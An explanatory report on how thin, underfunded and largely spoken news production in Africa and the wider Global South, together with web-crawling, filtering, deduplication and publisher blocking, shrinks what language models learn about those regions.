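# How uneven global news production shapes what language models know about underrepresented regions

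## How news is produced in Africa and the wider Global South, and how language models learn from text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns most of what it can state about the world from text that people wrote. News is especially valuable for learning about recent events and places that few books describe. But newsrooms write far more about some countries than others. In much of Africa and parts of Latin America and South Asia, newsrooms have few reporters and little money, and a large share of the news is spoken rather than written, so a model has much less text to learn from about Bangui than about Boston.

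News of an event reaches a language model in several steps. A reporter finds out what happened, and an outlet publishes the report as text. A company that builds models gathers that text, along with a vast number of other pages, into a training corpus, the collection the model learns from. Training turns part of the corpus into parametric knowledge, which the model can use to answer questions from its trained weights alone. News can also reach the model through retrieval, which doesn't require training on the report. The system searches the web after the user asks a question and gives the model the results. Both routes require someone to have written about the event.

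Researchers have looked for factual errors, stereotyped framing and value skew in language models' answers. Factual errors are the plainest of these failures, such as giving a wrong date, naming a minister who left office years ago as the current one, or describing an event that never happened. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, and it becomes stereotyped when every sentence in an answer about a country is correct but the answer mentions only war and poverty. Value skew is a systematic lean in a model's moral or political answers towards some populations or governments. Thin news coverage could explain all three, but many studies measure either the coverage or the poor answers, and few measure the link between them.

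### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Engineers feed the model a very long text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

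A language model picks up facts by learning to predict text. Thousands of documents state that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, and giving "N'Djamena" a high probability where the capital is named lowers the model's prediction penalty on all of them. The name of a mayor in a Chadian provincial town may appear in only two documents, which change the model's weights only a little, or in none. The model may then produce a plausible but wrong name, such as one with a common Chadian surname. Framing can arise the same way. If most sentences about a country concern fighting, words about fighting become likely continuations whenever the country is mentioned.

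Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers. Developers give the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of competing answers from people or other models, write principles, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns to follow instructions, refuse some requests and, in the better cases, answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and probably adds little information about Burundi. It matters more for value skew, because the people who rate answers and write principles have their own views of what a good answer is.

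Retrieval can supply facts that a model's weights lack, including any about events after the training corpus was completed. The system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches pages and places passages from them next to the question, so the model can take facts from those passages. This works if a relevant page exists, the search engine ranks it high enough and the model handles the page's language well.

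### Who pays for the reporting

A country's news ecosystem consists of the outlets, reporters, funders, agencies and audiences that produce its news. In much of Africa, its main weakness is a lack of money. Advertising is a main source of income, and it comes from few buyers. *Africa*, Reporters Without Borders' analysis for the 2025 World Press Freedom Index, traces it mostly to the communication budgets of the state and large companies. Such large buyers can punish a newsroom by no longer advertising with it. In Kenya, the telecom company Safaricom withdrew its advertisements from *The Nation* after the newspaper reported on the company's role in the surveillance of citizens' communications. Regulators can also hurt newsrooms financially. Mali's regulator suspended Joliba TV for six months, and the station's advertising revenue fell sharply. In Guinea, more than 700 people lost their jobs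 because two broadcasters lost their licences.

The index scores every country on economic, legal, security, political and social conditions for journalism. By 2025 the economic indicator was at a record low worldwide, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Economic fragility a leading threat* (2025). In Africa, Reporters Without Borders found falling economic scores in 80 per cent of countries. These scores grade conditions and don't measure revenue, but the decline is clear. A year later, legal conditions had replaced economic conditions as the fastest-worsening. Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) reports that the legal indicator fell in 110 of 180 countries and that the average overall score was the lowest in 25 years. According to The African Mirror's *Silenced, Jailed, Exiled* (2026), the organisation rated press freedom "difficult" in 24 of 48 countries in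 sub-Saharan Africa and "very serious" in five, and named economic trouble among the causes, along with war and the criminalisation of journalism.

Foreign donors often fund newsrooms that advertising cannot support. In several African countries the media depend on donor money. According to Megatrends Afrika's *Debating Trump 2.0 and Implications for Africa*, the US aid agency, USAID, paid for training, investigative journalism and support for independent outlets. In early 2025 the Trump administration stopped nearly all of this funding. Sabet and Abbott (2026), in *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, put the earlier support at between $135 million and $248 million a year, depending on whose count is used. The lower figure was about 35 per cent of all government funding for media abroad.

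Sabet and Abbott interviewed 68 people and surveyed 177 organisations in 41 countries. The median US grantee lost about $50,000 in 2025, or 35 to 40 per cent of its annual revenue. Its staff fell from sixteen to ten, and its journalists from eight to six. About thirty outlets without US support showed a smaller change that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the US funding cuts caused much of the decline, though the comparison group is small. The sample is worldwide and includes Ukraine's regional press and exiled outlets from Nicaragua and Myanmar as well as community radio in Liberia and Mozambique, so the medians are not African averages.

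The African cases in Sabet and Abbott show more concretely what was lost when USAID funding stopped. USAID programmes had been supporting 39 community radio stations in Liberia, 19 in Zambia and 55 in Mozambique. The volunteers who run such stations are typically unemployed young people, who leave once they find a salaried job and take their training with them. In Mozambique the programme gave each station about $40,000 a year, enough to keep staff by paying them the minimum wage. In Zambia a media support organisation lost over $400,000 for the year, and its staff fell from ten to four. In Libya the news platform El Kul, whose Facebook page had more than 1.3 million followers, stopped posting. It had drawn on reporters from all over the country. When a conflict in the town of Murzuk ended, other outlets credited one commander or another, while El Kul told the story through grandmothers who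 had fled and come back.

Most outlets in that study survived by cutting staff, pay and content. Capacity4dev's *Crisis in Journalism* summarises a rapid assessment of more than 50 countries, which found that dozens of outlets had closed. The two findings are compatible, since hundreds of organisations lost grants. African audiences also lost a foreign news source when the US government moved to close the broadcaster Voice of America, as DW's *Africa's press freedom hit hard by VOA shutdown, US aid cuts* (2025) reported. Other donors have not filled the gap. In Sabet and Abbott's survey, 48 per cent of respondents said that support from other international donors fell in 2025, and 22 per cent said it rose. AI chatbots add to the pressure because they use news content to answer questions and send fewer readers to news sites. This is one reason publishers want AI companies to pay for news.

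A newsroom short of money cuts foreign reporting first, including reporting from neighbouring countries. It buys stories instead from news agencies, organisations such as AFP and Reuters that sell or give their reports to other outlets. Africa No Filter's *How African media covers Africa* surveyed 38 editors and analysed the content of 60 outlets in 15 countries in September and October 2020. It found that 63 per cent of the outlets had no correspondent in any other African country and that a third of all coverage of Africa came from non-African sources. According to Global Voices' *African media perpetuating harmful stereotypes about the continent, report finds* (2021), AFP supplied 14 per cent of the stories, the BBC 9, Reuters 4 and Al Jazeera 2, and editors said they used agency copy because it costs less than correspondents. African agencies contributed very little. The data are six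 years old, but newsroom finances have not changed since then in any way that would make correspondents easier to afford.

Reliance on agencies affects the kind of news published as well as its origin. Africa No Filter classed 81 per cent of the stories as hard news, largely political and driven by events, and 13 per cent dealt with political violence, unrest or armed conflict. The foreign suppliers also do not cover the whole continent. The *Global Media Index for Africa 2024* (2024) scores international outlets on how many of the 55 African states they report on. Good coverage would score 80, but the average was 40, and AFP scored highest, at slightly more than 50. When many African sites run the same AFP report on Chad, a training corpus may gain a dozen pages that all repeat one account of what happened.

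### Large markets and thin ones

The volume of news differs as much within Africa as between Africa and Europe. For *A Computational Mapping of Online News Deserts on African News Websites*, Madrid-Morales, Rodríguez-Amat and Lindner (2023) listed more than 1,200 news sites in 39 countries. A program visited each site twice a day, from March to May 2021 for English and from April to May for French, and collected 519,004 articles. The list included 150 sites in Nigeria, 113 in Senegal, 105 in South Africa and 17 in Burundi. Nigerian sites published 105,243 of the articles and South African sites 76,766, so two of the 39 countries produced more than a third of the total.

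They then counted the cities that the articles named. Lagos was mentioned 14,500 times, Nairobi 5,037 and Kinshasa 4,710. Paris was mentioned 10,813 times and Barcelona 4,115, perhaps partly because of football. Cabinda in Angola, with about 739,000 people, and Dire Dawa in Ethiopia, with about 493,000, hardly appeared. They call such places "online news deserts", borrowing a term that American researchers coined for towns whose newspapers had closed. Most African countries had few local newspapers to close, because colonial rule kept a commercial local press from growing. Parts of Latin America are similar. In Brazil, more than 2,700 municipalities, half the total, have no locally registered outlet, and many in the north never had one.

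African sites also publish little about one another's countries. Of 413,761 articles on sites outside Nigeria, 3,268 mentioned Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. Ghanaian sites published 1,341 of them. Sites in Chad, which borders Nigeria, published 18 in French.

Some of the gaps may come from the method. Madrid-Morales and colleagues could not collect sites behind paywalls, including *Daily Maverick* in South Africa and *Nation* in Kenya. They searched only in English and French, so they may have missed the most localized reporting. Their list of city names also produced false matches, because a name like George is both a town in the Western Cape and a common first name. Within Nigeria, though, mentions of a city correlated strongly with its population density (0.78), which would be unlikely if the counts were mostly noise.

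Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa all produce a lot of news, but their press is not equally free. In the 2025 Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, South Africa ranked 27th, Kenya 117th and Nigeria 122nd. The organisation described Nigerian media ownership as concentrated among a few groups close to power. Audiences in these countries are also moving away from text. In the Digital News Report 2026, the Reuters Institute's annual online survey, 58 per cent of Kenyans used TikTok for news and 66 per cent used YouTube, the highest shares of any country surveyed, according to Khusoko (2026). In Nigeria the figures were 46 and 54 per cent. A Kenyan newsroom that focuses on video may reach more people but leave less text for web crawlers to collect.

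Chad is at the other end. As of May 2024, it had some ten regular newspapers, four private television channels (all in the capital) and about 60 radio stations, according to the BBC's *Chad media guide*. Poor infrastructure and a lack of advertising limit newspaper circulation, and only 13 per cent of the population used the internet at the end of 2021. Chad has several news websites, but the only outlet with national reach is a state radio station.

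The Central African Republic has few newspapers. Low literacy limits their reach, according to the BBC's *Central African Republic media guide*. Most outlets in the Media Landscapes directory have no official online presence, though the directory lists a Facebook or Twitter page for some of the papers. The leading independent radio station, Radio Ndeke Luka, belongs to a Swiss foundation, Fondation Hirondelle, and the UN peacekeeping mission runs another station. The state controls the television channel, the national radio and the news agency, according to State Media Monitor's *Central African Republic (CAR)* (2026), which also reports that the editor of *Le Quotidien de Bangui* had been in detention since May 2025. When a country has so few newspapers, losing one editor can noticeably reduce how much written news it produces.

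### Radio leaves little text

Radio is still the most common source of news in Africa. In Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing*, which draws on surveys in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, 59 per cent of people said they got news by radio every day or a few times a week. Television followed with 53 per cent, social media with 50, other internet sources with 38 and newspapers with 13. Interviewers spoke to 50,961 people face to face, in the language each person chose, according to Afrobarometer's *La manière dont les Africains s'informent évolue* (2026). The averages give each country the same weight regardless of population, so the share of all Africans who get news by radio this often may differ from 59 per cent.

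In the 28 countries that Afrobarometer has surveyed throughout the past decade, the share of people who regularly listen to radio fell by ten percentage points. The share who follow the news through at least one mass medium hardly changed, so the internet has mostly drawn people who already followed the news through other media. Radio remains easier to access than other media for women, rural people, the poor and those with little schooling, whose local news is also the least likely to appear anywhere else.

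Broadcasts are spoken, so a text corpus can include them only if someone writes them down. Some stations publish their bulletins online, but many have no website. Developers can transcribe broadcasts with speech recognition, but only if someone kept the recordings, and the software is least accurate in languages with few recordings to train on. News that circulates digitally may also leave no public text. Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, describes a voice note that passes from phone to phone over WhatsApp and is played aloud to fifty people in a minibus. Social media posts by ordinary users do not fill the gap, since only 6 per cent of Afrobarometer's respondents had posted about politics or community affairs in the past year.

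No one appears to have measured how much African news exists only as audio. Madrid-Morales and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether radio covers the towns that websites ignore. Radio surely covers some of them, but it has gaps too. Kenya had 36 community stations in 2017, Zimbabwe had 14 in 2022, and parts of South Sudan have no local media of any kind.

### What foreign newsrooms choose to report

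Foreign coverage could in principle make up for a thin local record, depending on what distant editors count as news. The classic theory comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), in which Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how four Norwegian newspapers presented crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed that an event is more likely to become news if it is large, unambiguous, unexpected, negative, culturally close to the reader and sudden enough to fit the rhythm of a daily paper, and if it involves powerful countries or people. They also suggested that an event weak on one of these factors has to be strong on others. A disaster in a distant, poor country would then have to be very large to be reported.

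Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, studied which of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 made the US television news. For the same expected coverage, a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one of similar type and size in Eastern Europe. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* reports a figure of 45 from the same study, which compares Africa with Europe as a whole. Asian disasters were no more likely to be covered than African ones of the same type and death toll, while those in South and Central America were about as likely to be covered as European ones. Coverage therefore varied too much within the Global South to treat it as a single category here.

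Ratios like these are calculated from a regression. If coverage rises with the logarithm of the death toll, with slope b, and African disasters receive g less coverage than East European ones with the same death toll, then an African disaster needs e^(g/b) times as many deaths to receive equal coverage. Because b is in the denominator, small changes in it can change the ratio greatly. With the same gap and half the slope, a ratio of 40 becomes 1,600. The "40 times" figure is therefore good evidence that the gap is large, but poor evidence of its exact size.

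The type of disaster matters even more than the place. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that for every person who dies in a volcanic eruption, 40,000 must die in a drought for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in a newer and much larger dataset of cross-border reporting by 466 news sources from 123 countries. Coverage was skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. This disadvantages Africa, where floods and droughts cause much of the harm from disasters.

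Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, tried to find out whether editors overlook events because they happen in Africa or because they happen in poor countries. Their method, FAME, takes the type, country and date of an event from a disaster or terrorism database and looks for matching articles. A keyword search narrows about 42 million articles to a set of candidates, and a language model then checks whether each candidate's title and first three sentences discuss the event. For 470 disasters and terrorist attacks in the first half of 2020, this produced 27,441 articles in English, Spanish and French. The median event had 13 articles in English and none in French, the main language of the written press in much of Africa.

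Cai and colleagues then tested 47 characteristics of countries and events as predictors of coverage. For disasters in US news, the death toll was the strongest predictor and the size of the country's economy also had an effect, but being in Africa made no significant difference. They conclude that GDP, rather than geography, explains the lower coverage of African disasters. In their data, a disaster in Nigeria still had to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get equal US attention, and a terrorist attack had to kill 21 times as many. For attacks, trade between the reporting country and the country attacked predicted coverage in all three languages.

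Because most African economies are small, a preference for rich countries still leaves African events with less coverage, even if editors don't consider which continent an event is in. None of the ten disasters with the most articles was in Africa. They included Cyclone Amphan in India (90 deaths, 2,723 articles), a volcanic eruption in the Philippines (one death, 2,617 articles) and two storms in the United States with no recorded death toll. However, the data cover only a short period in the spring of 2020, when newsrooms were occupied with Covid-19. Researchers have found similar biases in the coverage of civil wars.

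*How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (Madureira, Niekler and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the attention German newspapers give to landslides abroad matches the risk. The study grouped 54,806 articles from 2000 to 2024 into 4,567 "news events", each a run of days with coverage that ends after five days without any. It scored every country on its number of news events and its number of landslides, fitted a line through the two scores, and called a country overreported if it sat well above the line. It measured landslides in two ways, using EM-DAT, an international database of recorded disasters, and the World Bank's hazard map, a model that predicts where landslides should occur.

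| Share of countries | Global North, by EM-DAT | Global South, by EM-DAT | Global North, by hazard map | Global South, by hazard map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreported | 43.75% | 3.33% | 31.25% | 12.78% |
| As expected | 53.12% | 85.00% | 65.62% | 65.56% |
| Underreported | 3.12% | 11.67% | 3.12% | 21.67% |

Measured against EM-DAT, about 44 per cent of countries in the Global North were overreported, compared with 3 per cent in the Global South (here, the countries on the UN trade body's list of developing countries). This comparison exaggerates the gap because EM-DAT has strict entry rules, such as a minimum of ten deaths. German papers probably report many small Alpine landslides that block a road but kill nobody, and these never enter the database. Measured against the hazard map, the gap is smaller, at 31 against 13 per cent, but the map is a prediction and has errors of its own.

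Africa was less underrepresented in the German study than one might expect. It had 6.3 per cent of the news events, compared with 9.4 per cent of the landslides in EM-DAT and a 4.2 per cent share on the hazard map. Asia was clearly underrepresented, with 32 per cent of the news events but more than half of the landslides by either measure, while Europe had 36 per cent of the news events and about 8 per cent of the landslides. Some African countries were also heavily underrepresented, Côte d'Ivoire and Congo by one measure and Liberia and Gabon by the other. However, a language model sorted the articles by country, with about 88 per cent exact matches, so a few mistakes could change the results for countries that appear in only a handful of articles.

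### An invented flood in Bambari

Suppose the river floods part of Bambari, a town in the Central African Republic, after a night of rain in August, and eleven people drown. The flood is invented and the outlets are real, but what each outlet does in this example is a guess. By morning, Radio Linga, the town's community station, is reporting the flood in Sango. Media Landscapes notes that nearly all broadcasting in the country is in Sango or French. Listeners learn the names of the dead and hear neighbours complain about a drain that has been blocked since the spring, but nobody writes any of this down.

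Suppose a flood kills eleven people in the Central African Republic. A journalist at Radio Ndeke Luka in Bangui hears about it and posts a paragraph in French. The state news agency covers the minister's visit. AFP sends out a 120-word report, which a few sites in Cameroon and Senegal copy. Editors in Europe and the United States have little reason to cover the flood, because floods are common, the country is poor, and the death toll is low. The flood does pass the ten-death threshold for inclusion in EM-DAT, a disaster database, so its most lasting record may be a single row with a date and a death toll.

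Months later, a company collects pages for a training corpus. It may find half a dozen about the flood, most of them copies of the same AFP text, and deduplication software may remove all but one of the copies. Most other pages that mention Bambari are probably about the country's civil war. A model trained on this corpus will have been trained on only one or two accounts of the flood. If a user asks how many people died, the answer may be "I don't know" or a number that is plausible for a flood. If the user asks what Bambari is like, the answer will most likely be about armed groups. If the user asks who should have cleared the drain, the answer will be based on text from elsewhere about the duties of citizens and governments, because the corpus contains no local argument about the drain.

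A model with web search could do better. It might find the AFP report and give the correct death toll, or find only the state agency's page and describe the minister's visit. It will not find any mention of the blocked drain, which was reported only on the radio.

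## How much of that news reaches the training data

Most openly published training corpora begin with Common Crawl, a foundation that has copied web pages since 2007 and now adds up to five billion of them a month. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is a widely used cleaned version of the English pages, and FineWeb-2 covers more than a thousand other languages. A news article can be lost at six stages before reaching such a corpus: crawling, text extraction, language identification, quality filtering, duplicate removal, and exclusion at the publisher's request. Researchers have measured several of these losses for the web as a whole or for one language. Nobody appears to have measured them country by country for news, so the case that poorer countries lose more rests mainly on how the software works.

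### From a web page to a document

Common Crawl finds pages by following links from a list of known addresses. It cannot fetch every page, so it favours sites that many other sites link to, and a newspaper in N'Djamena with few inbound links may contribute only a handful of pages. When an outlet closes and stops paying for its web address, its archive disappears, except for the pages the crawler had already fetched. Common Crawl mostly misses outlets that publish only on Facebook.

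Two collections of world news can have few sources in common. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares Common Crawl's separate news feed with GDELT, a database that monitors news worldwide, for the first half of 2023. The feed contained 104 million articles from 27,032 web domains, and GDELT contained 96 million from 63,325. Only 4,626 domains appeared in both, so more than nine in ten of GDELT's domains were missing from the feed. English made up 44 per cent of the feed and 36 per cent of GDELT. The paper gives no breakdown by country, so its figures don't show whether African sites are missing more often than others.

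The number of pages a domain has in the feed is also a poor measure of how much reporting it does. One of the ten largest domains, tvsomalilandeurope.net, had 443,993 pages in six months, or about 2,450 a day. No newsroom could write that many, so most were probably not new articles. The shoe company Nike had more than 92,000 pages.

After a page is crawled, software tries to separate the article from menus, advertisements and links to other stories. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) built a Portuguese corpus from Common Crawl. They got about 100 billion tokens per crawl when they kept all the text on each page, and about 45 billion with Trafilatura, a program that tries to keep only the main text. Most of the difference is presumably clutter, but the program may also discard articles on pages with old or home-made templates, which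 offer fewer cues for identifying the main text. FineWeb uses only ordinary web pages, so a weekly that posts each issue as a PDF adds nothing to it.

Another program labels the language of each page. It makes most of its mistakes on languages that resemble another language and have little training text. A short report in Kirundi, the main language of Burundi, may end up among the Kinyarwanda pages from Rwanda, or the pipeline may drop it because the program's confidence score is low. Telling African languages apart is hard even for large models. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on identifying 517 African languages, and none was right more than 21 per cent of the time. Corpus builders use dedicated classifiers, which are better at this task, but many cover only a small share of those languages.

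Language filters can also remove English pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites, worked out where the people behind them were, and ran ten common filters over their pages. Some language filters overlooked English from certain parts of the world, and some quality filters favoured certain topics regardless of how well the pages were written.

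Quality filters either apply rules or use a trained classifier. Rule-based filters count things such as characters, punctuation marks and common function words, and discard pages with unusual values. When Almeida and colleagues applied two well-known sets of rules to their Portuguese pages, one removed about 20 per cent of documents and the other about 43 per cent. A radio station's one-paragraph bulletin could easily fail such rules because it is short. Trained classifiers score each page by its resemblance to a reference collection. OpenAI's reference collection for GPT-3 included Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. A report from a Malawian district council probably resembles these less than a *New York Times* feature does, even if it is accurate.

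Removing duplicates has a more mixed effect. The usual method, MinHash, cuts each page into overlapping runs of words and estimates how similar two pages are:

J = (runs that both pages contain) / (distinct runs in the two pages together)

MinHash finds near-duplicate pages by estimating their Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of word sequences two pages share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. It uses a random function to turn each sequence into a number, and keeps the smallest number for each page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals J, so repeating this with many functions gives an estimate of J. Suppose a site in Cameroon takes a 120-word AFP report and adds a local paragraph of 20 words at the end. With five-word sequences, the original has 116 and the longer version has the same 116 plus 20 more, so J is 116/136, or about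 0.85. If the threshold for duplicates is 0.75, only one version stays in the corpus, and it may be the one without the local paragraph.

Almeida and colleagues removed 40 per cent of their pages as duplicates within each crawl. Between a third and a half of the Portuguese pages survived both this step and the quality rules. For a country whose news is mostly agency copy, removing duplicates cuts many pages but little information, so the remaining pages are a better measure of how much original reporting there was.

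Some duplicate articles remain in the training data, and more of them are in English. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates only within each crawl, because models trained on a version cleaned across all crawls performed worse. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted state and public media articles from both FineWeb collections, then kept one copy per web address. This cut the English articles from 79 million to 21 million, but those in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million. An English article from these outlets therefore appears almost four times on average, and one in another language about once. The gap probably comes from the builders processing the two collections differently, but it still gives English reports extra weight in training.

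### How small losses compound

Each step keeps a fraction of what the previous one passed on, so the fractions multiply. The table traces a day's news from two imaginary countries through these steps, using invented numbers.

| Step | Country A keeps | Articles left | Country B keeps | Articles left | A's articles for each of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | | 10,000 | | 500 | 20 |
| Crawling | 80% | 8,000 | 60% | 300 | 27 |
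| Text extraction | 95% | 7,600 | 85% | 255 | 30 |
| Language identification | 99% | 7,524 | 90% | 230 | 33 |
| Quality filtering | 80% | 6,019 | 65% | 149 | 40 |
| Removal of duplicates | 80% | 4,815 | 65% | 97 | 50 |
| Publishers' exclusions | 60% | 2,889 | 85% | 82 | 35 |

In each of the first five steps, B's rate is at least three quarters of A's, but the gap between the countries still grows from 20:1 to 50:1. The last step narrows the gap because the example assumes that more of A's publishers refuse the crawler. In practice, a crawler checks for a refusal before it fetches anything, but the order of the steps doesn't change the product of the rates.

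The example also shows why an audit of the finished corpus cannot identify the cause of a gap. A ratio of 35 to 1 could come from these losses, or from one country publishing 35 times as much as the other with equal retention. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to follow the same articles from the newsroom to the corpus.

### What audits of open corpora have found

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an early audit of C4, an English corpus that Google made from one month of Common Crawl. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51 per cent were hosted on servers in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Guardian* were among C4's largest single sources. A later analysis, cited in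 the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, found that 13 per cent of C4's tokens came from news and media sites, a category that also included Wikipedia and the document-sharing site Scribd.

Server location exaggerates the American share, since many African publishers rent space on servers in Europe or the United States. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) instead used web addresses for all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Their program uses only the address, not the text. It checks first for an explicit country setting, then for a match in a table of 1.3 million known address patterns, then for hints such as "/uk/", and finally for a national ending such as .ng for Nigeria. It could assign a country or territory to only 25.6 per cent of the documents, partly because so many sites use .com.

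Of the labelled documents, 1.33 billion are in British English. Middle Africa, the UN's name for a group of nine countries that includes Chad, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has about three times Britain's population but only 20.5 million documents in English and 1.6 million in its other main languages. Even the 20.5 million may be too high, because for years anyone could register a free address ending in Gabon's .ga or the Central African Republic's .cf, and spammers did so in large numbers. Al Ghussin and colleagues exclude some endings that foreign sites commonly use, such as .tv and .io, but any foreign sites they missed would count as African text.

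The smallest group they discuss is Chichewa from Malawi, with 546 documents. Li and colleagues count about 103,000 Chichewa pages in FineWeb-2, so nearly all of these must have web addresses that do not point to Malawi. Small groups also tend to draw on very few sites. Of the nearly 6,000 language-region combinations with enough text to analyse, 34 per cent got more than half of their documents from a single domain. Eighty-three got all their documents from one, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated text.

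Counting by language avoids the problem of addresses. Li and colleagues' page totals for FineWeb-2 include:

| Language | Pages |
|---|---|
| Russian | 699 million |
| Spanish | 441 million |
| Portuguese | 200 million |
| Danish | 45.4 million |
| Hindi | 22.1 million |
| Bengali | 15.2 million |
| Icelandic | 3.0 million |
| Swahili | 1.2 million |
| Welsh | 832,000 |
| Hausa | 570,000 |
| Amharic | 428,000 |
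| Zulu | 127,000 |

Hausa has tens of millions of speakers but fewer pages than Welsh, and 7 per cent of the Hausa pages come from state or public media. Hindi has about half as many pages as Danish. Latin America appears far better represented, but some of the Spanish and Portuguese text comes from Spain and Portugal. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) says that all African languages together make up less than 0.5 per cent of FineWeb-2's documents. Its count for Russian is 605 million documents, so its figures and the page counts used here may come from different releases of the dataset.

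African news may still make up more than 0.5 per cent of the corpus. As Adebara and colleagues point out, Africa's major newspapers publish mostly in English, French and Portuguese, so a count by language groups a Lagos daily with *The Guardian* and a Dakar daily with *Le Monde*. The low figures show how little of the text is in languages such as Hausa or Amharic. Country labels are a better measure of how much is about Nigeria or Ethiopia, but three quarters of documents have none. No audit of FineWeb yet combines country labels with a filter for news.

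Researchers have also counted datasets rather than web pages. Almeida and colleagues report that in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of public text, speech and video datasets used in AI, data from South America made up less than 0.2 per cent on average, and the share did not seem to be rising. *AtlasNLP* (2026) catalogues the datasets that language-technology researchers have published and records which countries they represent. Thirty-nine of 197 countries had no dataset explicitly attributed to them, and 121 had ten or fewer. However, only 18 per cent of the records stated a country, so some of the apparent gaps may be gaps in documentation.

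### Collections built from news

A few researchers have assembled news from the Global South directly. *BENI Global 10* (Nabil, 2026) provides 522,397 articles about the economy in ten languages: Bangla, Hindi, Turkish, Indonesian, Portuguese, Arabic, Vietnamese, Filipino, Swahili and Urdu. It is meant to help forecasters measure economic sentiment outside the English-language press. Native speakers translated keywords such as "inflation" and "remittances", and a program searched about 2.8 million existing articles for them and removed duplicates. Human readers checked samples and judged 89 per cent of the selected articles to be relevant. They also found that the keywords had caught 92 per cent of the relevant articles available.

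The languages are very unequally represented. Vietnamese has 100,000 articles and Bangla 99,164, while Swahili, the only language from sub-Saharan Africa, has 7,223, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Eight of the ten languages have no usable publication dates, so it is hard to tell which events an article could inform a model about. Nabil is also inconsistent about the sources, attributing the Hindi and Urdu text first to a news aggregator and later to Wikipedia.

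Such a collection is tiny for training a model, at about half of one per cent of what Common Crawl's news feed gathered in six months. It also leaves out English and French, and therefore most of the African press. It is more useful as a sample of what people in Dhaka or Nairobi read about their own economies, which a researcher can compare with the web corpora.

### Whether blocking makes the imbalance worse

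News publishers can ask for their pages not to be collected by listing crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies which found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. If the outlets that opt out are the hardest to replace in a training corpus, blocking would widen the gaps in its coverage.

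At the end of 2023, the Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and found that those in the Global North generally blocked OpenAI more often. The rate was 79 per cent in the United States and 20 per cent, or only three sites, in Mexico. Later counts in the Global South covered many more outlets. *The Protocol Gap*, a report on Brazil, found that 7.2 per cent of news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in November 2025. A companion report found a rate of 30.4 per cent among 263 South African sites in May 2026, according to Davis (2026), in *'Extraction without compensation'*. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* compares the South African count with the Reuters figures for the North. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because large sites block more often than small ones and the Reuters Institute looked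 only at large ones.

If a corpus would have held 90 American articles and 10 Mexican ones, the 2023 opt-out rates would leave about 19 American and 8 Mexican articles, raising Mexico's share from 10 to 30 per cent. Opt-outs could well raise the South's share of news in this way. But the corpus would still lose 2 of its 10 Mexican articles, and removing American articles adds no information about Mexico.

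A model may even learn less about poor countries, because much of the reporting about them comes from large Northern publishers, and many large publishers block crawlers. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* found that only nine of the 50 biggest news sites permitted Common Crawl's crawler. Li and colleagues found that the number of English pages from editorially independent public broadcasters, including the BBC, fell several-fold in 2024, which they attribute to publishers opting out. The number from state-controlled outlets fell far less. The BBC is one of the main foreign suppliers of stories to African newsrooms, so when it blocks crawlers, the training data loses African news too.

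Within a country, blocking changes which outlets remain in the training data. In South Africa the outlets that block are mainly large publishers, while small, community and vernacular ones stay open, often because they lack technical staff or depend on Google for readers. A publisher can refuse Google's AI training crawler and still appear in ordinary search results, but it may have to leave search to keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries. A corpus could therefore contain a larger share of community news from South Africa and lose the newsrooms that can afford long investigations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern among 3,668 outlets rated for reliability. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. The highly rated group's share of FineWeb's tokens fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 release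 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. They do not divide these outlets by country.

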